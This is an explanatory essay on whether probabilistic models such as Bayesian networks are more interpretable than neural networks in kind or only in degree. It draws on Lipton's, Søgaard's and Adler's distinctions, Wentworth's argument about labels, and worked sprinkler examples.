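# Is the interpretability gap between probabilistic models and neural networks one of kind or of degree?

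## Probabilistic models, neural networks and the meanings of "interpretable"

In machine learning, interpretability is roughly the degree to which people understand how a model works. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, start from a similar definition and cite a survey that counts a system as interpretable if a person can understand its operations "either through introspection or through a produced explanation". Discussions of interpretability often contrast probabilistic models, commonly seen as interpretable, with neural networks, commonly seen as black boxes. A probabilistic model specifies a joint probability distribution over a set of variables, which assigns a probability to every combination of their values. A neural network is a function built from layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions, with weights usually learned from data.

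If the interpretability gap between probabilistic models and neural networks is one of kind, probabilistic models have something that neural networks lack, whatever the size of either. If it is one of degree, anyone trying to understand either type of model faces the same problem, and it is worse, perhaps much worse, for neural networks. The "kind or degree" wording comes from the discussion under John Wentworth's 2022 LessWrong post, *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. One participant concluded that somebody who learns a probabilistic model from data mostly gets "a difference in degree rather than difference in kind", and added that it was not clear whether the difference in degree is large or important. Statisticians and philosophers of science had argued over versions of the question well before that.

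### A Bayesian network at work

The probabilistic model that people usually have in mind is the Bayesian network, or Bayes net. Heckerman (1996), in *A Tutorial on Learning With Bayesian Networks*, defines it as a graph together with a set of probabilities. The graph has a node for each variable and arrows between nodes, and no path along the arrows ever leads back to its starting point. The probabilities are conditional distributions, one per node: they state how probable each value of a variable is for every setting of its parents, the nodes whose arrows point into it. Multiplying them together yields the joint distribution:

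P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × P(x₂ | parents of x₂) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Most of the information in the graph lies in its missing arrows. Each one means that, given the values of a node's parents, the node is independent of the other variables upstream of it. These independences greatly reduce the number of probabilities needed. A full table for 20 yes-or-no variables needs 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 entries, while a Bayes net in which no variable has more than three parents needs at most 160.

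A simple probabilistic model might have three yes-or-no variables: rain, a sprinkler and wet ground. Rain has probability 0.2, the sprinkler is on with probability 0.3, and neither influences the other. Rain and the sprinkler each have an arrow to wet ground. The ground is wet with probability 0.99 given both causes, 0.9 given only rain, 0.8 given only the sprinkler, and 0 given neither.

| Rain | Sprinkler | Probability of the situation | Probability that the ground is then wet | Product |
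|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.0594 |
| yes | no | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | 0.9 | 0.126 |
| no | yes | 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 | 0.8 | 0.192 |
| no | no | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 0.3774, the probability that the ground is wet at all. Suppose somebody steps outside, finds it wet and wonders about rain. The two rainy rows contribute 0.0594 + 0.126 = 0.1854, so the probability of rain is now 0.1854 / 0.3774, or about 0.49, up from 0.2. Then she learns that the sprinkler was on. Only the two rows with the sprinkler on remain, and the probability of rain drops to 0.0594 / (0.0594 + 0.192), about 0.24. The sprinkler accounts for the water, so the wet ground is hardly evidence of rain any more. (Had the sprinkler been off, rain would have been certain, because in this model nothing else wets the ground.)

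This pattern is usually called explaining away. Rain and the sprinkler are independent until we observe their common effect, the wet grass. After that, learning about one changes the probability of the other. In *Introduction to Machine Learning*, Alpaydın (2010) uses a similar network with different numbers and calculates the probability that the sprinkler was on instead. Seeing wet grass raises it from 0.2 to 0.35, and then learning that it rained lowers it to 0.21.

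This kind of calculation, which computes the probabilities of some variables from the values of others, is called inference. The figure 0.49 appears nowhere in the network, so somebody has to work it out. That takes a minute with three variables, but in general it can be very hard. Heckerman reports that exact inference in an arbitrary Bayes net with discrete variables is NP-hard, which means roughly that nobody knows a method that stays fast on every large network. Even approximate inference is NP-hard. The difficulty comes from loops in the graph, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and many practical networks are simple enough to avoid it. Still, a person could understand every table in a Bayes net and be unable to tell what the tables jointly imply.

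### A neural network at work

The simplest neural network of any interest has two layers:

h = g(W₁x + b₁)

y = W₂h + b₂

Here x is a list of input numbers and y is the output. W₁ and W₂ are grids of adjustable numbers called weights, and b₁ and b₂ are further adjustable numbers called biases. The function g acts on each number separately; a common choice leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without g, the two layers would reduce to a single weighted sum. The entries of h are the activations of the hidden layer, one for each unit, or neuron. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations vary with the input. Deep networks repeat the first line many times, using each layer's output as the next layer's input.

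A network of this form can reproduce the wet-ground probabilities exactly. Let rain and sprinkler be 1 for yes and 0 for no, and take three hidden units:

P(wet) = 0.9 × g(rain) + 0.8 × g(sprinkler) − 0.71 × g(rain + sprinkler − 1)

With rain alone the result is 0.9, with the sprinkler alone 0.8, with neither 0, and with both 0.9 + 0.8 − 0.71 = 0.99. The parts are also easy to understand. The third unit is active only when both causes are present, and it corrects for counting the water twice. So the form of a neural network doesn't rule out intelligible parts.

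What the little network cannot do is run backwards. It goes from causes to wet ground and contains no probabilities for rain or the sprinkler themselves, so it has no answer to the question of whether it rained. The Bayes net states a distribution over all three variables and therefore fixes the answer to any question about them. (The families also overlap, since a neural network may supply the conditional distribution at a node of a Bayes net.)

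People rarely write such weights by hand. Training normally starts from random weights, compares the network's outputs with the desired outputs on a batch of examples, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. The error is measured on the final output, and usually nobody sets a target for any hidden unit. *The Story So Far*, an explainer on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes large language models as "grown, not built" for this reason. It also points out that the person with the computer can see all the neurons, the connections between them and which neurons activate when the model answers. All the numbers are available, but it is difficult to work out what they mean.

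The field of mechanistic interpretability works on that difficulty. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define it as the search for explanations of neural networks that are, among other things, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. They argue that the search makes sense because networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. If they are right, a network's opacity reflects what is currently known about it and need not be permanent.

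### Hidden variables, and models that nobody wrote

An observed variable is one whose values appear in the data. A hidden, or latent, variable is part of the model, but its values are not in the data and must be inferred or computed.

Heckerman gives the example of a thumbtack that may come from a magic shop and can land on its point (heads) or on its head (tails). He describes beliefs about the tack with a hidden variable that has three states: heavily weighted towards heads (probability 0.4), heavily weighted towards tails (0.4) and normal (0.2). The state is never observed, so it can only be inferred from throws. A tack weighted towards heads lands heads with average probability 20/21, one weighted towards tails with 1/21, and a normal one with 1/2. After a single throw that lands heads, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the first state from 0.4 to about 0.76 and lowers that of the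 second to about 0.04. The hidden variable has a clear meaning because Heckerman defined its states before any throws.

Hidden units play the corresponding role in a neural network. They are hidden in the sense that the training data contain no column for them, and so no record of what they should track, although an engineer can print their activations to many decimal places.

Whether a variable has a clear meaning therefore depends largely on where it came from. Heckerman uses credit-card fraud to show how a person builds a Bayes net by hand. The builder first picks the variables: whether the current purchase is fraudulent, whether the card was used to buy gas in the last 24 hours, whether it was used to buy jewellery in that time, and the age and sex of the holder. Then she draws arrows from causes to effects, from fraud to gas and from fraud, age and sex to jewellery. Last, she fills in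 the probabilities for the variables she has already defined. A node stands for a recent gas purchase because she chose to model gas purchases and knows which record supplies the value.

Even then, building a readable graph takes some care. One way to find the arrows is to put the variables in an order and ask which earlier variables each one depends on. The order fraud, age, sex, gas, jewellery gives the sparse graph just described. If the builder starts with jewellery and gas and leaves fraud for last, she gets an arrow between every pair of variables. Both graphs can represent the same distribution, but the second is nearly useless for understanding how fraud works. Heckerman's remedy is to use causal knowledge, which people often have readily available.

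Other Bayes nets are learned partly or wholly from data. In the simplest case, a person draws the graph and only the probabilities are estimated. When the data are complete, this is close to counting. Someone whose prior is equivalent to having seen one rainy day and one dry day, and who then records 6 rainy days out of 30, would estimate the probability of rain as (1 + 6) / (2 + 30), or about 0.22. Other methods search for the graph as well. The arrows then no longer come from a person, but the nodes still have the names of the data columns. Nodes lack names only when the method can also add hidden variables. It may, for example, add a node with three unnamed states because doing so improves the fit.

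People often compare a small, hand-written Bayes net with a large, trained neural network, so the two models differ in size and in how they were made as well as in family. A participant in the discussion of Wentworth's post blamed the "learning" in "deep learning", arguing that a neural network can be interpretable if a person chooses a meaning for each neuron in advance and designs the weights to match, and that the models people praise as interpretable are mostly ones that no algorithm learned. This seems right as a warning about the usual examples, but it goes too far as a claim about all Bayes nets, since learning them from data is an old and active subject.

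### Three kinds of transparency

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers kept claiming their models were interpretable without defining the term. He divided transparency, meaning an understanding of how a model works, into separate notions, and his terms are still used.

A model as a whole has **simulatability** if a person can take its inputs and parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. "Reasonable" is vague, but Lipton thinks this matters little, because human patience varies by only a few orders of magnitude and models vary by far more. He also notes that the notion may have two parts, the size of the model and the computation needed for a prediction. A decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions, can be enormous but need only a few steps from root to leaf. A Bayes net can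 have tables that fit on a page but require more calculation than a person could finish.

**Decomposability** means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a decision tree might correspond to all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. The inputs themselves must be intelligible, so models with anonymous or heavily processed inputs do not qualify.

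**Algorithmic transparency** is about the training procedure. For a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs, mathematicians understand the shape of the error surface and can prove that training converges to a unique solution. Lipton wrote that no one had a comparable understanding of why the training methods for deep networks work, or could guarantee in advance that they would work on a new problem.

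Lipton uses these notions to test the popular claim that linear models are more interpretable than deep neural networks, and concludes that it is not strictly true. Linear models are more algorithmically transparent, but on the other notions the comparison depends on the model. A linear model with very many inputs is no longer simulatable, and a compact neural network may be easier to step through. A neural network can also be more decomposable, because deep networks tend to take raw or lightly processed inputs, while a linear model often needs elaborate hand-made ones to reach the same accuracy. Lipton cites his own work with colleagues on clinical records, where linear models approached the performance of recurrent neural networks (which read a sequence step by step) only by giving up decomposability. He grants that linear models have the better record in studying the natural world, but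 knows of no theoretical reason why this must be so.

Lipton says little about Bayesian methods, but his notions apply easily enough to them. The sprinkler network has all three kinds of transparency, and so does the fraud network if a person fills in the numbers or estimates them from complete records. When a Bayes net with hidden variables is learned from data, however, the usual algorithms guarantee only a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves, and a different starting point may lead to a different solution. Probabilistic models therefore differ importantly in algorithmic transparency, and some are closer in this respect to neural networks than to the sprinkler network.

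Lipton notes that humans have none of these forms of transparency. People explain their decisions afterwards, and the process that produces the explanation may have little to do with the one that produced the decision. He calls the equivalent practice for models post-hoc interpretability, which includes captions, visualisations and lists of similar cases. Deep networks do rather well by this standard because they learn rich internal representations that can be visualised or described in words. But an explanation can be plausible and wrong. In the later version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, he adds that research on such explanations has so far "dodged the issue of correctness", sometimes by asking people which explanation they prefer.

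### Structure and names

A cruder distinction from the 2022 discussion fits the dispute over the two families better. A participant who works on probabilistic programming, the practice of writing probabilistic models as computer programs, conceded that methods for learning Bayes nets or programs from data often leave the variables with uninformative names. But the participant, like others in the thread, thought two properties should be kept separate. Structural interpretability means being able to follow how a model's parts combine to produce its output, whatever the parts are called, and naming interpretability means being able to give each part an accurate human description.

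The sprinkler network shows that a model's structure can stay clear when its variables lose their meaning. If we rename the variables A, B and C, a reader can still see that A and B are independent causes of C, compute that C raises the probability of A to 0.49 and that B then lowers it to 0.24, and say that A and B compete to explain C. But the reader can no longer tell that the model is about the weather and a garden. Wentworth starts from this loss to argue that probabilistic models look readable in large part because of their labels.

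The reverse is just as possible. Researchers might find a neuron in an image-recognition network that responds reliably to trees and to nothing else. They could then name it accurately without knowing how earlier layers detect a tree or what later layers do with the result. Both properties are also matters of degree, since someone may be able to follow half of a model or name one unit in ten.

Simulatability is a demanding version of structural interpretability because it requires that one person be able to step through the whole calculation. A large Bayes net may fail that test and still let an engineer trace how one part of it works, much as people maintain programs that nobody has read in full. Decomposability is close to naming interpretability, but Lipton requires that each part have an intuitive explanation, and such an explanation may be false. His example is a linear model of flu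 risk with vaccination among its inputs. The weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the other inputs include signs of old age, infancy or immune deficiency. The label "effect of vaccination on flu risk" sounds equally natural for either weight, but it cannot be true of both.

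## What would make the gap one of kind

The participant who conceded in 2022 that the gap is mostly one of degree did so only for probabilistic models learned from data. The exchange began with the claim that probabilistic models make it easier to build a system from parts that each have their own job. In a reply, a defender of Wentworth's post accepted this as a quantitative advantage. For the same system, a probabilistic model would be more interpretable, or people could handle a more complex system before they lost track of it. But the defender argued that most of the work of interpretability is finding out how a model's internals correspond to things in the world, and that this problem is basically the same for both families. The participant's agreement doesn't cover models built without learning, but refusing to use learning is a handicap that "will probably eventually be a big deal".

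Neither of them defined "degree" or "kind", and the answer depends a good deal on the definitions.

### Adler's distinctions

The philosopher Mortimer Adler defined differences of kind and degree in *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes* (1967), for a dispute over whether humans differ from other animals in kind. *Intellect* (Adler, 2020), a reprint of a chapter he wrote some twenty years later, gives a short version. Two things differ in degree when they share a property and one has more of it, as two triangles may differ in area. They differ in kind when one has even a single property that the other lacks, as a triangle has angles and a circle has none. Two things can differ in both ways at once, so being able to follow half of a model, or name one unit in ten, doesn't show that the gap between the families is only one of degree.

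Adler then divides differences in kind into superficial and radical ones. A difference in kind is superficial if an underlying difference in degree causes it. People can walk on ice, swim in water and inhale vapour, but all three consist of the same molecules moving in different ways and at different speeds. Economos (1968), in *Identity and "The Difference"*, a RAND Corporation paper on Adler's book, explains that in such cases one thing lies above a critical threshold on a continuum and the other below it. A difference in kind is radical if no such threshold adequately explains it. Economos also reports a weaker category, the merely apparent difference in kind. Here two things lie far apart on a single scale, and people mistake the distance for a difference in kind because they have no intermediate cases at hand.

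A difference in readability between models could be merely apparent, superficial or radical. Someone who finds the sprinkler network readable and a huge language model opaque may be seeing a merely apparent difference, since people can build models of every size in between, and readability may decline steadily as size increases. If people can't hold models above a particular size in memory, they will grasp smaller models as a whole but not larger ones. That difference in what people can do would be real but superficial, because size explains it. The difference is radical only if probabilistic models owe their readability to something in their form that neural networks lack at any size. Switching from neural networks to probabilistic models could solve the interpretability problem, rather than just ease it, only if the difference is radical.

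Adler hesitates to give even one example of a radical difference in kind from the rest of nature, because he expects that somebody could find an underlying difference in degree. Differences in kind may be easier to find among mathematical objects. Economos observes that properties without degrees tend to be formal, such as being odd or prime. Similarly, a model either specifies a joint distribution or does not. But it is difficult to show that such a formal difference matters to the people who have to understand the model.

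She objects that, by Adler's definition, a man with two whole arms differs in kind from a man with one, although nothing about the second man made the loss necessary. Similarly, a Bayes net usually has labels and a neural network usually doesn't, but anyone can write a name next to a neuron. She also objects that every physical object differs from every other in its position, so radical differences could be everywhere unless Adler restricts which properties count. For a model, the obvious restriction is to properties that help somebody understand the model.

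### A test for the two families

A difference of kind between the two families should therefore remain when we compare models with the same task, size and origin (written by a person or learned from data by an algorithm).

The task matters because the usual examples perform different tasks. One participant in the 2022 discussion complained that Wentworth's small causal diagram doesn't do anything in particular, while the neural network in the post recognises trees. A fairer comparison would be between the neural network and an old-fashioned program that looks for long vertical edges with brown between them.

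A comment under *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* pointed out that a probabilistic program may need far fewer parameters than a neural network for the same problem. If so, comparing the two at the same task and size would make one of them needlessly large or poor at its job. Needing fewer parameters could be very valuable in practice, but an advantage that comes entirely from smaller size is superficial in Adler's sense, even if the advantage is large.

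Origin is easier to vary, because both families include models designed by hand and models learned from data. In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts designed networks of simple threshold units by hand, choosing the connections so that the units computed specific logical functions. Heckerman's tutorial includes a Bayes net of the influences on high-school students' college plans, with arrows chosen by scoring possible graphs against survey records.

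| | Written by a person | Learned from data |
|---|---|---|
| **Probabilistic model** | Heckerman's fraud network: a person chose the nodes and drew the arrows | Heckerman's college-plans network: the nodes are survey questions, and a score selected the arrows |
| **Neural network** | McCulloch and Pitts's logical networks: the designers knew what each unit computed | A large language model: training set the weights, with no targets for hidden units |

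The usual comparison is between the fraud network and the language model, which differ in both row and column in this table. Among models that a person wrote, the gap nearly disappears. For example, the three-unit neural network for wet ground is about as easy to explain as the probability table it reproduces.

Among learned models a large gap remains, but the two examples are poorly matched. The college-plans network has a handful of nodes, each a named survey question, while the language model has an enormous number of hidden units. A fair comparison would require giving the Bayes net a great many hidden nodes or cutting the neural network down to a few named inputs. The philosopher Anders Søgaard has tried something close to this.

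### Which properties make a model opaque

Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, separates two ways in which a model can be opaque. It is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is training-opaque if they cannot say how its parameters came out of the training data. He considers five properties that writers have blamed for opacity:

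- size, or the number of parameters
- continuity, or calculating with continuous values
- nonlinearity
- instrumentality, or reliance on hidden variables without a defined meaning
- incrementality, or learning from small batches of data in a particular order

He takes a small model that everybody considers transparent, adds one property, and judges whether the model becomes opaque. He starts from decision trees and naive Bayes classifiers. A naive Bayes classifier is a simple Bayes net in which the class, such as "positive review", is the only parent of every other variable, so part of his test uses probabilistic models.

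Size makes the classifier inference-opaque, even though each of its probabilities can still be read separately. Suppose it judges film reviews by their words. For a short review, a person can say that these eight positive words outweigh those four negative ones. As reviews get longer, too many words matter for anyone to keep in mind, and often no short list of words decides the result.

The other properties do not produce inference-opacity by themselves. Small naive Bayes classifiers are continuous and small decision trees are nonlinear, yet neither is inference-opaque. Søgaard also gives a two-step function like those in neural networks. The first step returns 3x + 4 if x is above 30 and x otherwise. The second step multiplies that result by 4 and adds 3 if it is above 15, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. With a little work, a reader can figure out that the whole function returns x up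 to 15, 4x + 3 from there to 30, and 12x + 19 above 30. A reader could not follow a long chain of such steps, but Søgaard attributes that to size.

On instrumentality, he compares a hidden unit to mass, which is the product of volume and density. Nobody finds mass mysterious, and he adds that small probabilistic models with hidden variables, such as topic models (which sort documents by inferred themes), also seem transparent.

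Training-opacity has a different source. Each parameter of a naive Bayes classifier reflects a simple statistic of the whole data set, so a person can explain any one of them even if there are a million. A perceptron, a neural network with a single layer, can end up with different weights if it is trained on the same examples in a different order, so even one with two weights is training-opaque. Søgaard therefore concludes that incremental training is enough to make a model training-opaque, unless the algorithm provably reaches the same result in any order, as one method for growing decision trees does.

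He concludes that nothing about the opacity of deep networks is unique to them, and hypothesizes that no small model is inference-opaque. If he is right, the gap in following a model's inferences is at most superficial. But his evidence is examples and his own judgements about them, not experiments with readers, and he grants that he has no proof that size is the only source of opacity. His answer to one objection is also weak. Critics may say that deep networks are opaque because they are large, instrumental and incremental all at once. He replies that online random forests, which are large collections of decision trees grown as data arrive, also have all three properties, and that people usually call them transparent. But if size is enough to make a model opaque, large online random forests are opaque even if people call them transparent.

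The argument about mass is also limited because mass is easy to understand only thanks to physicists having long known what it is. Søgaard notes that people traditionally classify clustering methods as transparent, though these methods sort data into groups that may match no familiar category. With a small clustering model, a reader can see why an item was put in group 3 but may still not know what group 3 is. His result therefore concerns structural interpretability and doesn't settle the question of naming interpretability.

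Sensitivity to the order of the data doesn't separate neural networks from probabilistic models, though it looks more like a difference in kind because an algorithm either has it or doesn't. Søgaard counts incremental versions of clustering as training-opaque too, and Bayes nets with hidden variables have the related problem of local optima.

### What makes simple models readable

In *ML interpretability*, Räz (2024) examines models that people already find interpretable: linear models, small decision trees and two related models that are more flexible. He finds four things that make a model harder to understand: more inputs, larger size, more complicated curves for single inputs, and interactions that involve more inputs or take a more complicated form. The term −0.71 × g(rain + sprinkler − 1) in the wet-ground network is a simple interaction, because it makes the effect of rain depend on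 the sprinkler. Deep networks are hard to understand in all four respects.

All four are matters of degree, and they trade off against each other. A small decision tree may contain interactions among many inputs and still be easy to read, because each interaction is a sequence of yes-or-no decisions. Dividing models into interpretable and uninterpretable would require a single score for interpretability and a principled threshold, and Räz doubts that either is easy to find.

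Räz does find a qualitative difference among the readable models themselves. Someone who knows how a linear model responds to a change at one point knows how it responds everywhere. With a decision tree, they can't infer the behaviour in one region from the behaviour in another, so they have to start at the top and see how the tree divides up the inputs. People understand the two models in different ways, yet Räz rates both as highly interpretable. So even if people read Bayes nets in a way that doesn't work for neural networks, such as by looking for missing arrows, this wouldn't by itself show that Bayes nets are more interpretable.

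Räz deliberately treats a model as a function from inputs to an output, not as a probability distribution, and sets aside whether the model captures anything in the world. His four dimensions therefore apply directly to the predictions of a naive Bayes classifier, but not to a Bayes net as a joint distribution. Extending them to Bayes nets gives a mixed result, because a sparse graph limits the interactions within each conditional probability table but not those that arise when inference combines the tables.

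### Models that belong to both families

Some models are both probabilistic models and neural networks, because they specify a joint distribution and consist of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions with trained weights. If the form of a probabilistic model guaranteed readable parts, these models would have them.

A sigmoid belief network is a Bayes net in which every node is on or off. Each node computes a weighted sum of its parents, and the sigmoid function turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

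P(node is on | parents) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), where s = bias + weighted sum of the parents

Suppose we model the wet ground this way, with a bias of −1.01, a weight of 3.21 for rain and a weight of 2.40 for the sprinkler. The model then matches the earlier probabilities of wet ground whenever at least one cause is present. With neither, it gives 0.27 instead of 0, because three adjustable numbers cannot fit four arbitrary table entries. The node for wet ground is now an ordinary neural-network unit, but we can still use the model to infer causes from effects. Observing wet ground raises the probability of rain from 0.2 to 0.35, and then learning that the sprinkler was on lowers it to 0.24.

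A sigmoid belief network with three named variables is as readable as any other Bayes net. One with thousands of hidden nodes, trained on images, is still a Bayes net, and we can still inspect every conditional distribution, but it is harder to read because its hidden nodes have no names.

The units of a Boltzmann machine are either on or off, and symmetric weights, rather than arrows, connect them in pairs. The probability of a complete pattern of units is proportional to e raised to the sum of the weights between all pairs of units that are both on, plus a bias for each unit that is on. Getting the actual probability requires dividing by the sum of these exponentials over all patterns, and a machine with only 100 units has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, patterns. A one-line formula specifies the joint distribution, but for a large machine nobody can usually compute the probabilities exactly.

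A variational autoencoder has a very simple graph, with an arrow from a set of hidden variables to the data, such as an image. A neural network called the decoder turns values of the hidden variables into a distribution over images, and a second network, the encoder, approximates the inference from an image back to the hidden variables. Nearly everything anyone would want to understand is inside the decoder, and the graph doesn't show how the decoder works.

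One participant in the 2022 discussion suggested that such models have an advantage of their own, because a person can investigate a hidden variable by changing it and seeing what changes in the generated image. But models that generate observations have this advantage whether or not they define a joint distribution. The participant's own example was the generative adversarial network, a kind of neural network that produces images without specifying how probable each one is.

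Hybrid models also show how a probabilistic model can lose its readability. Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing (2017), in *Contextual Explanation Networks*, review graphical models (probabilistic models drawn as graphs) that have neural networks as components. In a simple graphical model with linear terms, a parameter directly expresses an association between two variables. Replacing the inputs with representations from a deep network, or the linear terms with neural networks, makes the model more powerful, but its parameters no longer express "crisp relationships" between the variables.

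Al-Shedivat and colleagues define a probabilistic model in which a neural network produces the weights of a small linear model, which then makes the prediction. In one task, the system classifies households as poor or not poor. The network produces the weights from satellite images, and the linear model applies them to survey answers. A reader can see which answers counted for a given household, and that the weights differ between urban and rural areas. But it is as hard to tell why the network produced those weights for that image as it is to explain the output of any other deep network. A single probabilistic model can therefore contain both a part that people can read and a part that they can't.

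### A neural network written as a Bayes net

The families overlap even more than these examples suggest, because any feedforward neural network, in which signals run only from inputs to outputs, can be turned into a Bayes net. Make each input, hidden unit and output a node, and draw an arrow wherever one feeds into another. The graph has no cycles, because signals never return to an earlier layer. Then give each hidden unit a conditional distribution without any uncertainty:

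P(h | x) = 1 if h = g(W₁x + b₁), and 0 otherwise

For continuous values, the right-hand side becomes a delta function, which puts all the probability on a single point. The only thing the neural network doesn't supply is a distribution over the inputs.

In the wet-ground network, the hidden units become three deterministic nodes: h₁ is 1 if it rains, h₂ is 1 if the sprinkler is on, and h₃ is 1 if both are true. If we add the earlier probabilities for rain and the sprinkler, the probability that it rains, the sprinkler is on and the ground is wet is

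0.2 × 0.3 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.99 = 0.0594

which matches the original Bayes net. The other rows match as well, so the converted network also gives a probability of 0.49 for rain when the ground is wet.

This construction rules out one version of the claim that the gap is one of kind, namely that every Bayes net is readable simply because it is a Bayes net. If that were true, every feedforward network would be readable too. Søgaard similarly argues that because neural networks can generally be translated into decision trees, anyone who considers all neural networks unintelligible must also consider some decision trees unintelligible.

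The construction produces a Bayes net with a node for every step of the neural network's calculation, which is as hard to understand as the original network. The construction therefore doesn't show that Bayes nets and neural networks are equally interpretable in practice. A missing arrow in the fraud network is a claim about cards and purchases, whereas one between two hidden units in a converted image classifier mostly reflects how the engineers wired the layers. One participant in the 2022 discussion said that a neural network is technically a Bayes net, but that people who compare the two usually have in mind a smaller Bayes net that captures the important information in the neural network.

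Another participant turned this into a better argument for a difference in kind. Suppose researchers analyzed a trained neural network and found that it was running a known inference algorithm on a large Bayes net. That would be enormous progress, even if the Bayes net itself remained mostly unreadable. People who use a Bayes net directly already have this knowledge. Someone replied, partly accepting the argument but adding that a Bayes net and a neural network, compared directly, are both circuits that limit which parts can affect each other.

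The Bayes net's advantage seems to survive when it is compared with a neural network that has the same task and the same number of parameters, with both learned from data and full of hidden variables that nobody has named. The engineers still know which distribution the Bayes net specifies and which algorithm draws conclusions from it, but they have no comparable description of what the neural network is computing. Size doesn't explain this difference in structural interpretability. Economos's point about the man with one arm still applies, though, since researchers might one day find such a description for the neural network. And even with the Bayes net, the engineers would know how it reached its conclusions about the hidden variables but not what those conclusions were about.

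## The argument that labels make probabilistic models look readable

Wentworth thinks that interpreting a model consists entirely of finding out what its variables are about, and that writing the model in the language of probability doesn't help with that. *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* starts from a kind of diagram made popular by Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who did much to develop Bayesian networks in the 1980s. In the diagram, the season influences both rain and the sprinkler, either of those can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. Every arrow matches common sense and the diagram looks very readable, which Wentworth attributes largely to the words on it.

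He doesn't number his premises, but the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A model's calculations do not use its labels.
2. Interpreting a model means connecting its internal variables to things in the world.
3. Checking that a node labelled "tree" really tracks trees is no easier than checking that a neuron does.
4. Therefore, neural networks are not less interpretable than probabilistic models.

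The conclusion follows from premises 2 and 3 alone. Premise 1 is there to answer the obvious objection that anyone can find out what a node means by reading its name. If the calculations never use the name, the name can be wrong without affecting the model's behaviour.

Wentworth's example of successfully interpreting a neural network is finding a neuron that responds robustly to trees. He grants that single neurons are probably not the right things to look at, and that he is glossing over some difficulties with the word "robustly". The corresponding task for a Bayes net would be to erase all the labels and work out from the rest of the model what each node stands for. He thinks the two tasks are basically identical.

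### The garden network as a model of sleep

To show that the calculations don't depend on the labels, Wentworth reuses Pearl's diagram for a different subject. The season now affects his bedroom temperature and his exercise, which both affect how well he sleeps, and his sleep affects his productivity the next day.

The three-variable garden network is small enough to try this with numbers. Suppose we rename its variables and leave every probability as it was:

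| Garden | Sleep | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| It rained | The bedroom was cool | 0.2 |
| The sprinkler was on | The person exercised | 0.3 |
| The ground is wet | The person slept well | 0.3774 |
| Rain, given wet ground | Cool bedroom, given good sleep | 0.49 |
| Rain, given wet ground and the sprinkler on | Cool bedroom, given good sleep and exercise | 0.24 |

A computer would do the same arithmetic for both models. Exercise now explains away the cool bedroom, just as the sprinkler explained away the rain. Wentworth calls the labels "suggestively-named LISP tokens", after a programming language long popular in AI research, and adds that the model would work equally well with random strings.

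Premise 1 is hard to dispute as a claim about computation, since the labels don't change what the computer calculates. But they do determine which facts would make the result wrong. The renamed network is a bad model of sleep because it gives a probability of 0 to sleeping well in a warm bedroom without exercise, so a single good night under those conditions refutes it. If people sleep well on 30% of nights under those conditions, the probability that the bedroom was cool, given good sleep, is 0.1854 / (0.3774 + 0.56 × 0.3), or about 0.34 instead of 0.49.

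### Labels that come with the data

One participant in the 2022 discussion objected to premise 1, arguing roughly that variables have labels because the data have labels, and that this is true in deep learning too. On this view, removing the labels changes the model's content, because the model then describes an unknown process instead of a known process in the world.

Whether this refutes the premise depends on whether "removing the labels" means changing only the names or also the source of the data. Suppose the rain node gets its values from a rain gauge. If an engineer renames the node "cool bedroom" but leaves the gauge connected, the node still tracks rain and its new name is false. If she replaces the gauge with a bedroom thermometer, the node tracks temperature, whatever its name. The objector is right that a model of rain has content that the bare numbers lack, but that content comes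 from the gauge, and the label only records it. The objection therefore doesn't refute Premise 1, although the sleep example makes the premise look stronger than it is because it changes the subject matter along with the words.

The objection also helps probabilistic models less than one might expect. Engineers know what the inputs and outputs of an image classifier represent for the same reason that they know what the rain node represents, and hidden variables come without labels in both families. Probabilistic models do have one advantage. A useful Bayes net can have no hidden variables, as Heckerman's college-plans network shows, whereas a neural network without hidden units can do little more than add up its inputs.

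Another participant pointed out that removing the labels leaves a model's predictions just as good but stops an outsider from checking its reasoning against what she knows. With labels, somebody can explain that the pavement is wet because it was raining, and that it was raining because it is spring. Without them, the explanation is that the pavement is wet because node_129368 is near 1, which is because node_19387645 is near 0.7. Pearl's case for causal diagrams relies on people using labels to bring their own knowledge to a model.

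### Pearl's case for causal diagrams

Pearl uses the season and sprinkler diagram as a running example in *Causality* (2000). Like Heckerman, he recommends drawing arrows from causes to effects. He argues that people find judgements about causes more meaningful than judgements about statistical independence, and make them more reliably.

Causal arrows also let a reader work out the effects of an intervention. Each node and its parents represent a separate mechanism, which someone can change without disturbing the others. To predict what happens when a person switches the sprinkler on by hand, the reader deletes the arrow from season to sprinkler and keeps the rest of the diagram. With that arrow gone, the sprinkler being on is no longer evidence of a dry season, as it would be if the reader had only observed it.

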